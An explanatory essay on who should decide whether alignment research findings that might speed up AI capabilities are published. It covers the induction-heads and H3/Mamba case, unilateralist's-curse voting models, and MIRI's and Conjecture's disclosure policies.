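# Who should judge whether an alignment researcher's idea is too dangerous to publish

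## What is being judged, and what makes an idea dangerous to publish?

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers or users intend and avoid causing serious harm. Some of its findings also advance capabilities (what AI systems can do), because understanding why a model behaves as it does may help someone build a stronger or cheaper one. Researchers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous do not want to hasten it, so they question whether some findings should be published at all. They disagree about whether the judge should be the author, senior colleagues, staff of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) or a review board with fixed rules of membership and procedure.

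The debate takes place mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums, and a handful of organisations have written their own policies. These sources contain many arguments but very few cases in which anyone traced a publication's effects.

In a September 2020 post listed on LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for a shared policy on publishing research. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to decide alone, and she knew of no organisation that compared its internal rules with anyone else's. She wanted criteria for judging a result, places to go for advice, and guidance on what to do with a result that fails the test, such as showing it to a narrow circle or perhaps continuing the experiments in secret. In the discussion, she suggested treating a result as more dangerous the more progress it makes toward an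 ingredient still missing for powerful AI, the more concrete it is, and the more it would surprise the field. She noted that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be dangerous to publish. One commenter argued that no rule written in advance would do as well as judgment on the details of a case. Another wanted the wider machine-learning community to help write the rules, but Kosoy declined because that was the community she wanted to withhold results from.

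### How safety work speeds up AI

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems stronger or cheaper to train. Alignment research can do the same by accident, and the clearest examples come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers writing about the publication of such work in 2023, described three ways this can happen. A finding can itself be an improvement, it can give someone else the idea for one, or the research can produce tools that speed up the trial and error engineers use to improve models. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no interpretability method that had directly made a network more capable, but they knew of two papers motivated by interpretability.

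Hobbhahn and Chan took little comfort from interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far. They suspected that it was still too weak to do much for anything, and that it would become more dangerous as it became more useful for safety.

### The word "infohazard"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard", now usually shortened to "infohazard", in 2011. His definition, which *Information Hazards* reproduces, covers any risk from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Since the definition is about risk, the harm need not occur. According to *What are information hazards*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an infohazard even if the technology later proves safe. So someone who judges a finding before publication may be right to warn about it even if no harm follows.

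Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, objected in July 2022 to using "infohazard" so broadly. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, he wanted to keep the word for facts that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel she is halfway through. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox does the reader no harm, but society would still prefer that nobody had it. He settled on "exfohazard" for information of that kind. A reply under the post defended the older usage because people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense. Both words are still in use. *Can knowledge hurt you*, an explainer from 2025, equates exfohazards with what a researcher named Sandberg calls external information hazards.

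In arguments over alignment research, "infohazard" mostly has the broad meaning of information whose spread could cause serious harm, above all by speeding up AI capabilities. Yudkowsky's distinction still matters, because a person who holds this kind of information has no selfish reason to keep quiet and may gain reputation or job offers by publishing it.

### Degrees of publication

"Publish or withhold" is too coarse a choice. Hobbhahn and Chan set out four steps, in order of effort and readership:

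1. The author sends a private document to a trusted circle, a small group of people who will treat it as confidential. Newcomers to the field are usually outside it.
2. The author posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where anyone can read but an unusually large share of readers care about safety.
3. The author puts a paper on arXiv, the public server for research preprints, which is the minimum for academic recognition.
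4. The author submits to a major conference, with a larger and more mixed readership.

Work released at one step can reach the audience of another. A popular Twitter thread about one interpretability researcher's forum post brought it to academics who would never have opened the forum. Researchers can also publish a paper without advertising it, an option raised in the replies to Kosoy. This relies on the volume of machine-learning papers to keep the paper from being noticed.

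These steps cannot be reversed. An author who has kept a result private can release it next year, but an author who has released it cannot take it back, because readers and web archives keep copies and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advised authors to be cautious by default and to consult someone more senior when in doubt. Irreversibility is also why the unilateralist's curse matters here. The curse is the tendency of an act to happen too often when any one of several people can do it alone. An author's record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one is safe, since a few findings account for most of the benefit and most of the harm.

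### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

One frequently discussed case involves a 2022 study of transformers, the network design behind most large language models, by a team at Anthropic, a frontier lab. Transformers use an operation called attention, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others in the text, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. The study examined induction heads, the parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" likelier the next time "Ada" appears. The team offered preliminary, indirect evidence that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

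Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding for a different purpose. They wanted to replace attention with state space models, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward and apply a linear update to it with each token. These models need less compute than attention on long texts but had performed worse on language. To find out why, the team tested small two-layer models on an induction task and a related recall task, citing Anthropic's argument that tasks of this kind underlie in-context learning. Existing state space models did badly, and the team concluded that they lacked the ability to remember the token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens at a distance.

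The new layer, H3, supplies both. A first state space model remembers the preceding token. A multiplication then works as a gate, and lets a value through only if the preceding token was the right key. A second state space model stores the value, and a last multiplication releases it when the key turns up again. Fu and colleagues reported these results, where perplexity measures how badly a model of about 125 million parameters predicts ordinary web text, so that lower is better:

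| Layer | Induction score | Recall score | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

A few months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3, again using induction and recall tests to help choose its design. At 335 million parameters, the model matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation.

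Nobody disputes that these teams drew on interpretability, but people disagree about how much it helped them. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that researchers behind the two papers they had in mind confirmed the influence, and *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post on the affair, quotes the Hyena team's thanks for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". An acknowledgement does not show how much later the same idea would have come without that research. Fu and colleagues also credit earlier state space models and a less compute-intensive variant of attention as sources for H3. In their tests, H3 on its own beat Gated State Spaces by three points of perplexity, but the gap shrank to 0.2 once each had two attention layers, even though Gated State Spaces had all but failed the induction test. That is one dataset and one model size, but it suggests that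 the part of the design that came from interpretability mattered less in the hybrids, which gave the best results.

The forum post predicted that architectures of this type would probably not become the state of the art. A reply, evidently Chan's, went further, saying he knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a leading model. He added that the lack of examples proved little, because a single one could matter a great deal.

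*Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and H3 co-lead Tri Dao, introduced a state space model whose updates depend on the input, and again included an induction test. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. On a separate copying test, H3 scored 57.0%, and 99.7% when they swapped their new mechanism into it, so the decisive improvement on that test came from their mechanism, not from H3. After reading the paper, Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, but he called this the strongest argument that interpretability had concrete effects on capabilities, and he found his earlier reassurance substantially weaker.

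By the end of 2025 NVIDIA was building language models mostly out of Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers among them, because attention needs a store that grows with the text while a Mamba-2 layer keeps one of constant size (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time, and claims, based on NVIDIA's own comparison, five times the throughput of other leading open models at equal accuracy. According to *C3P* (2026), the genome model Evo uses StripedHyena, a descendant of Hyena. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of the field, considers state space layers more likely to complement transformers than to replace them fully.

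So the method mattered, mainly as a way to make large models cheaper to run. How much Anthropic's study hastened it is unknown, but based on the figures above, I think its share was small. A reviewer of the induction-heads study in early 2022 would have had to foresee H3, then Mamba, then NVIDIA's hybrids. Even readers in 2023, who already had H3, underrated what would follow.

### What a reviewer has to find out

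In this debate, a reviewer is anyone other than the author who is asked whether an idea is safe to publish. Unlike a journal's peer reviewer, this person judges the idea's danger rather than its quality.

Suppose an independent researcher is studying the internals of a small language model. She changes one component to make it easier to read, and the change also seems to cut the cost of training by 20%. She can afford only small runs, so she cannot tell whether the saving would hold in larger models. Hyena's saving was also 20%, on a model with about 1/1,600 as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra. Her reviewer needs answers to three questions, and the best person to ask is different for each.

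The danger depends partly on whether the idea works. Most ideas do not, or they work on small models but weaken on large ones. Several experienced researchers on LessWrong argue that ideas are plentiful and that knowledge of which ones work is scarce. On that view, her measurement is more hazardous than the bare idea, and a larger experiment that confirmed it would be more hazardous still. Anyone with enough computing power and skill could run that experiment. Engineers at a frontier lab might be able to judge the idea without it, because they may remember a similar attempt that failed, and labs seldom publish their failures.

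The danger of publishing an idea depends partly on whether others already have it. A literature search can show whether the idea is already public, but not whether labs are using it in secret. If every frontier lab already uses it, publication helps only their slower competitors, but if none does, publication may help all of them at once. Finding out takes inside knowledge, and even insiders have only part of it, since an engineer at one company can only guess what the others are doing. Outsiders tend to overrate the novelty of what they find because they can't see much of the work at the frontier.

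One test is whether publishing an idea would help safety more than it speeds up capabilities. Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, says the company treats no research area as "blanket safe to publish" and weighs expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration case by case. A reply to Kosoy's post proposed a simple model of this tradeoff, in which safety and capabilities each advance toward a threshold and everything depends on which gets there first. In this model, a small result does good if its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is higher than the ratio for the rest of the world's research. If the world produces one unit of safety for every ten of capabilities, a result that yields one for every five passes the test. Kosoy answered that the author's own output should be counted too, because someone whose results usually far exceed the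 world's ratio can lower the overall ratio by adding one that barely beats the world's.

Nobody can measure these units, so the model mostly shows what people disagree about. Knowing lab secrets does little to settle that disagreement. A reviewer needs to know the safety field and have some view of how the arrival of powerful AI will go, and alignment researchers' views on that differ widely. Some would keep nearly every idea about AI private. Others, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, think that secrecy would deprive a young field of people and criticism, and that beginners in particular worry far too much about publishing their ideas.

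For the researcher with the 20% saving, the capabilities gain is easy to see, but the safety benefit is not. Cheaper training does not by itself make a model safer, though what she learned about the component might. She could publish that finding and leave out the saving, but a competent reader who makes the same change will see the same drop in training costs.

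## Why not let the author decide?

By default, the author decides. Anyone can post a result on a forum or preprint server, so any other arrangement requires the author's agreement. The researcher who thinks she has cut training costs by 20% could publish tonight, and there is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to her.

### What the author knows

The author knows which experiments failed, which choices she made on a hunch and what she left out of the write-up. Research on peer review suggests that this knowledge helps authors judge their own work. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,342 authors who had several submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2023 and ranked them by quality. Over the next sixteen months, the papers that authors ranked first collected about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked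 last. Reviewers' scores separated strong papers from weak ones less well. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by an author, while 14 had the highest initial score among an author's submissions. Reviewers gave the most cited paper a lower score than its authors' other submissions.

Citations measure influence rather than danger, but a finding can't speed anything up if nobody uses it. An author who can sense which of her ideas others will build on therefore has one of the abilities a reviewer needs.

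The author is also the one who loses out if the idea isn't published. A researcher without a permanent job who withholds her best result loses a paper she would have shown to employers, while a reviewer who tells her to withhold it loses nothing and may say no too easily. She can also decide without waiting for anyone to read a draft. And if she decides alone, she doesn't have to share the idea with advisers who could repeat it.

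### Credit, overconfidence and other people's silence

Authors are much worse at judging how good a paper is than at judging which of their own papers is best. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, another large machine-learning conference, for the probability that each paper would be accepted. The median answer was 70%, although the question included the conference's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. The actual rate that year was 25.8%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, more confident authors were no more likely to have their papers accepted. Chance in the reviewing explains part of the mismatch, but not why authors overestimated so much more often than they underestimated. Co-authors who ranked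 the same joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, so there may be no single author's opinion to rely on.

Deciding whether to publish means judging how dangerous a finding is in absolute terms, which is the kind of judgment that went wrong in that survey. Overconfidence can also lead an author to withhold a harmless idea, because if she overrates the idea she will overrate its danger too, while an author who underrates her idea may post it as a minor trick.

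Researchers' wish for credit favours publication. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, described how researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory answered their critics by relying on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general appeals to the pursuit of knowledge. They defended their own interests, as competition for funding and recognition obliges scientists to do. Current scientific incentives also discourage researchers from seeking advice early, according to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article on dangerous biology.

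An author also can't see what other people have decided to keep quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he noticed that uranium releases more neutrons when it splits than it takes to split it, and realized that this could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and some of them plausibly made the same vow. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

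An author who finds nothing published on her idea may be the first to have it, or several people may have had it before her and judged it too dangerous to share. Their decisions would be evidence against publishing, but she can't tell how many people made them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his co-authors named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders' independent estimates of an item's worth will be too high about as often as too low, but the highest bidder wins, and the highest estimate is probably too high. Publication works the same way if any one of several people can publish the idea.

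In their model, N people each know of a finding. Its true value is V, which is positive if publication would do more good than harm. Each person sees V plus an error of her own and publishes if the sum is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, one person mistakes the harmful finding for a good one with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the probability that at least one of the N does so is

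P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five people each estimate the value of publishing a finding, and each would publish if their estimate is positive. The true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person would publish with probability 0.16, but the probability that at least one of them does is 0.58. That probability rises to 0.82 with ten people and 0.97 with twenty. Nobody in the example is selfish or careless. The average of their estimates would tend to be close to the truth, but whether the finding is published depends on the most optimistic one.

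Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite.

The three philosophers propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, anyone who acts for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

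The most obvious alternative is for the people concerned to share their evidence and reasoning. This often fails with dangerous research, because people who know the same secret may not know of one another, and whether to share it may be the very thing in dispute. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, as a careful bidder lowers her bid. She asks what the finding would be worth if she were the most optimistic of everyone who knows about it, since only then does her decision change anything. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold she should use when true values vary as widely as the errors in estimating them. With two people, each should publish only if her estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. If four people follow this rule, the chance that they release a finding of value −1 drops from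 0.50 to 0.09, and they still release one of value +1 with probability 0.94. But she has to guess how many others know, and few people can do the calculation for a real decision, where they aren't given a number for the finding's value.

People can also keep their own beliefs and let someone else decide, a policy the three summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They may defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how it would go. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide. If everyone else who knows of a finding really defers to its author, she is in the same position as the tallest person, and the risk falls from 0.58 to 0.16. The curse is an objection to letting *every* author decide about the same idea, or each co-author of a paper, but it does not by itself show that one author judges badly.

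### One veto, a majority or the median

Here is how six rules compare if the five people have the same independent errors as before. The probabilities follow from the model above.

| Rule | Harmful finding (value −1) gets out | Useful finding (value +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may publish | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
| One chosen person decides | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| At least two must favour publication | 0.18 | over 0.99 |
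| At least three must (a majority) | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| At least four must | 0.003 | 0.82 |
| All five must, so each has a veto | 0.0001 | 0.42 |

Giving each person a veto almost eliminates harmful releases, but it also blocks the useful finding with probability 0.58. This exactly mirrors the problem with freedom to publish, because the most pessimistic of the five decides instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues also count such cases as part of the unilateralist's curse. A universal veto would be especially harmful in alignment research, where a few people would keep nearly every idea about AI private.

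A majority vote does well on both counts. With an odd number of voters, a majority favours publication exactly when the median estimate is above zero, so one wildly wrong person cannot swing the result. The average of the five estimates does slightly better in the model, with a 0.01 chance of releasing the harmful finding, but it is more fragile in practice because a single exaggerated estimate can shift it a lot.

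A lone author can get much of this benefit with little effort. If she asks two people and goes with the majority of the three, the harmful finding is published with probability 0.07 and the useful one with probability 0.93, so she makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than she would alone. If she asks one person and gives that person a veto, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.71. That is safer, but she loses more than a quarter of her useful findings.

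An author who consults five people one after another and publishes as soon as one agrees has also recreated the situation in the first row of the table.

### Where the assumptions fail

*Shared errors.* A majority vote of five people is less reliable when they make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as a mistaken view of how soon powerful AI will arrive. The chance that a majority favours publishing the harmful finding then rises from 0.03 to 0.11. If they share all of it, five votes are no better than one, and the chance is 0.16. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) is more reassuring, citing a theorem that allows some correlation between votes without making the majority perform worse. But the loss in this example is considerable, and people in a small field whose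 senior members trained and worked together probably share a good deal of their error.

A comment under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post that criticises the idea of the curse, gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinions from one guru. An act that the guru favours appears to have majority support, although only one person has thought about it. The commenter warned that pressure to conform also discourages the independent thinking that makes a vote informative. He suggested that people form their own views of the world but combine them before they act.

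The model assumes that a judge's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the prospect of credit raises the author's estimate by one standard deviation, she publishes the harmful finding with probability 0.50 instead of 0.16. A majority vote of five people with the same bias would approve it just as often, so a vote helps only if the other voters don't share her bias. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post, warns that one careful person's analysis is no evidence that a finding is safe to publish. This is too strong for an unbiased judge, who in the model is about five times as likely to approve the useful finding as the harmful one. For the biased author, the ratio is only about two.

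The calculation so far assumes that releasing a harmful finding does as much damage as releasing a useful one does good. But nobody can undo a disclosure, so a mistaken release may do much more harm than a mistaken delay. If harmful and useful findings are equally common, requiring four of five votes to publish is better than requiring a simple majority once a harmful release does more than about five times as much damage as a useful one does good. Requiring all five votes is better than requiring four only when that ratio exceeds about 150. Both thresholds are lower if harmful findings are more common than useful ones.

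Much of the disagreement over secrecy is about this ratio. Someone who believes that a single insight could hasten a catastrophe may accept a ratio of 150, and so a veto for everyone. Others would point out that silence also does harm that is hard to see. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, published reading notes on information hazards that summarise an essay along these lines. The essay argues that a secretive group first gains an advantage and then slowly loses it, because outsiders cannot correct its mistakes and insiders no longer have to justify their decisions to anyone. The notes advise some scepticism, since the essay offers no examples.

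The three philosophers would give a vote to everyone able to act, mainly because that group is relatively easy to identify. They concede that this may skew the result, since people who thought an activity harmful may never have acquired the skills for it and so would have no vote. This plausibly applies to interpretability, where those able to publish a result are mostly those who thought the work worth doing. The 2013 draft notes in a footnote that including outsiders is also difficult, because they cannot judge a secret without being told it, and telling them releases it. The draft suggests that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. Kosoy would probably not accept this for machine-learning researchers in general, since she thinks they are the people to keep results from.

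Lone dissenters have done a great deal of good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If that respect has weakened, as they think it may have in science, the offset is no longer needed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that conformity still holds back progress nearly everywhere, and that people who want caution should base their case on specific harms.

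Armstrong offers a better way to tell when the curse matters. Institutions often control it, so individuals don't have to. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch them. He thinks the curse is serious where no such safeguards exist, as with rare but extreme risks, weak regulation or new technology, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three. Nothing like a drug trial takes place between the posting of a machine-learning result and its use. The author's own judgment is usually enough for ordinary findings, but there is a strong case for asking others about the rare finding that could matter greatly.

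### The laxest organisation

One reply to Kosoy's post accepted the argument for consulting colleagues but pointed out a limit. If every researcher talks to senior people in her organisation before publishing, the decision passes from the person with the lowest standards to the organisation with the lowest standards. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with national laws, since the country with the most favourable view of a project will be the one to allow it.

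The objection is correct, but moving the decision from individuals to organisations still greatly reduces the risk. Suppose 25 people, five at each of five organisations, all know of a harmful finding. If each person decides alone, the probability that it gets out is 0.99. If each organisation decides by majority vote, the probability is 0.15. The gain shrinks when colleagues think alike. If the members of each organisation share all their errors, the probability rises to 0.58, the same as for five people deciding alone.

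The objection has more force, however, when an organisation is lax rather than unlucky. If one of the five sets a lower bar and approves anything its members rate above −1, it has an even chance of approving the harmful finding, and the overall probability rises from 0.15 to 0.56. The other four can do little to prevent this, even if they are careful.

Scientific publishing has the same weakness, because authors can take a rejected paper to another journal. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asks whether the unilateralist's curse explains an experiment in which scientists built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-ordered DNA fragments. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the scientists' paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The Bulletin does not give the reasons for the rejections, so the case shows only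 that one journal's refusal does not stop publication. By the time the paper appeared, a press release, a World Health Organization report and an article in *Science* had already made the experiment widely known, so the journals controlled little beyond the release of the details.

The commenter who replied to Kosoy also warned that an organisation that fears a rival's lower standards has a reason to tell the rival less, and may hold back findings that would make AI safer. They still thought that within an organisation, talking to senior colleagues was the obvious thing to do, and they wanted much more work on standards that organisations could share.

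## Whom have alignment researchers asked to judge?

Two alignment organisations, MIRI and Conjecture, have published rules about who may release their findings. The other proposals on record are advice to individual researchers, and one funder polled senior people about a single decision. The evidence comes from the organisations' own announcements, forum posts and a long critique by two anonymous writers, and it covers people's plans much better than their actions.

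### MIRI: internal by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked for years on the mathematical theory behind alignment. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy MIRI (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and the usual reason for release would be that staff expected a specific benefit to safety.

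MIRI screened some results even before 2018. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe before they released it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering. From 2018, staff needed a reason to release a result, where previously they had needed a reason to withhold one.

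Soares defended the change by comparing two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, shows how large the error in a result could be but can't make ordinary computation faster. He wrote that MIRI should distribute its insights as widely as possible if they were like that. Probability theory doesn't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that do. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, so he wanted "potentially very long" delays.

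He also wanted the policy to make it easier for researchers to think. Several of them, Soares included, noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, a researcher could tell colleagues an idea first, and MIRI would consider its danger only before telling anyone else. The evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not compare their output with and without the policy.

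MIRI did not say who would make the "explicit decision", what voting rule they would use, or whether a researcher could appeal. The nearest thing to a rule is a footnote about the closed retreats, where participants understood that an idea would get out only after a tedious process and with everyone's active support. This in effect gave each participant a veto. Soares did not extend that rule to the whole institute.

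He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and raise money. Whoever made the decision would know more if they waited, but waiting would also leave other researchers less time to build on a result and make it more likely that someone else would spend time rediscovering it.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences.

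Scott Garrabrant, who led part of MIRI's theoretical research, forecast how much progress its published work would make in 2018 in each of five areas. The work fell short of his forecast in three areas and matched it in two. MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than he had expected, and warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. Outsiders could no longer tell whether MIRI had made little progress or had kept its progress private. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

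In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In its strategy update for 2024, MIRI ranked policy and communications above research, and at the end of that year it referred to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" (MIRI 2024). Soares did not blame secrecy for the failure, and nobody outside MIRI can check whether it contributed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Secrecy could therefore lead someone to spend years on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned.

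### Conjecture: a coordinator and outside voters

Conjecture is a for-profit alignment company in London, founded in late 2021 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Leahy came from EleutherAI, an online collective that builds open language models, and he wrote that dangerous ideas had been hard to handle in a community that worked in public. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) specifies who decides much more exactly than MIRI's announcement does.

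It covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities, but it interprets that broadly. Even telling an outsider that the company uses a published technique for training networks faster counts as a leak. Each project has one of three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the project.
- Private: only certain groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation.
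- Public: anyone may know.

The project's leader sets its secrecy level together with an infohazard coordinator, the one person in the organisation who sees all its secret projects and decides on disclosure. Any employee can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. New projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start as secret by default.

Leahy, the chief executive, was also the coordinator. If he could not serve, the role passed to Alfour, then to Black, then to a fourth colleague. When a team disagreed about sharing a secret with someone new, Leahy decided. When the team agreed, he could still veto the newcomer, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information against that person. He also decided whether a leak had been deliberate, in which case Conjecture would dismiss whoever was responsible. If Leahy was suspected,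 Alfour would judge the case and might bring in outsiders.

Leahy had less power over release. Moving a project from secret to private required the agreement of every project member and of Leahy as coordinator, so he could block the move but could not force it over a member's objection. To make a private project public, every member had to agree again, and the members also had to consult "external trusted sources" and obtain "a strong majority of approval". Conjecture did not specify how large a majority was strong, how many outsiders there should be, what they would read or how soon they had to answer.

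The model of independent errors used earlier to compare voting rules gives an idea of how strict this is. Suppose a secret project has three members besides the coordinator, and four of five outsiders must approve. A harmful finding of value −1 would almost never get out, while a useful finding of value +1 would get through both steps with probability 0.41. With ten members, that probability falls to 0.12. Colleagues who think alike, or who want credit for the work, would approve more often than the model predicts, but adding members would still lower the probability. One commenter on the policy pointed out that, oddly, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, which is also when it becomes harder to keep.

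Conjecture named four people as examples of the outsiders it was considering: Yudkowsky; Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier worked at OpenAI; and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. It was still contacting candidates, promised to add them once they confirmed, and invited readers to suggest others. All four had given feedback on the policy, but there is no record that any of them agreed to serve or that outsiders ever voted on a project. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), drops the names and the invitation but keeps the rule about a strong majority.

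Conjecture had published the policy partly so that other organisations would adopt similar rules and could then share secrets with more confidence. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) quotes Conjecture as saying that many people were "verbally supportive", but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. Its two authors stayed anonymous for professional reasons and told readers not to assume they were unbiased, but they showed Conjecture a draft and included its response.

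The critics objected mainly that the policy concentrated power in the chief executive, Leahy. Only he could see all the work, so employees might not know whether the company was adding to the danger from AI. The critics could not tell how serious this problem was, because they did not know how much Conjecture was keeping secret internally. They also complained that the company was withholding details of its new research programme, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build systems that reason in humanlike ways. They suggested that Conjecture could show any details that really were hazardous to a small pool of trusted safety researchers, similar to the panel in its own rules.

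Several researchers had left by then. Two who published jointly under the pseudonym janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability staff left after the company changed direction. The rule requires every member to agree, but it does not specify whether someone who has left still has a vote.

Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter at an all-staff meeting. One commenter asked for a public update after six months and joked that secrecy might prevent it. Another warned that a busy coordinator could slow down every project. The current version, which no longer lists the four names, does not include the reviews' findings.

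### Trusted circles and promises

Most people who write about alignment on the forums have no coordinator to ask. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed in 2023 that these writers sort their own work by risk. Under their proposal, work with a high potential to advance capabilities should go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and work with a low potential can go to everyone.

They advised that new insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because such insights can lead to changes in a model's design or training. Methods for detecting what a model represents carry less, and a paper that adds another example to a known finding carries very little. An author in doubt consults a senior colleague for advice, but nobody can overrule the author.

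Authors can ask a senior person only if they know one. One poster on LessWrong had an idea for making existing AI systems interact with the world in a more humanlike way. He suspected that it might be a capabilities advance, but also that people in the field had already tried it without success. His options included posting it, telling a friend closer to AI research, emailing MIRI, asking the AI model Claude, spending a week or more on tests, and forgetting about it. He later reported that he had told the friend and done nothing more. This is one of the few recorded cases where someone describes both the consultation and the outcome, though he didn't report what the friend thought.

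A circle also needs a rule for when members may pass on what they hear. Participants in another forum discussion worked out one that protects the person who shared the idea. If Alice tells Bob something she considers dangerous, and he would otherwise have learned it a year later, he must tell nobody for that year, even if he thinks it is harmless. The rule lets Alice confide in people who disagree with her about the danger. It also leaves the decision to the more cautious of the two, and Bob has to guess when he would have found the idea himself.

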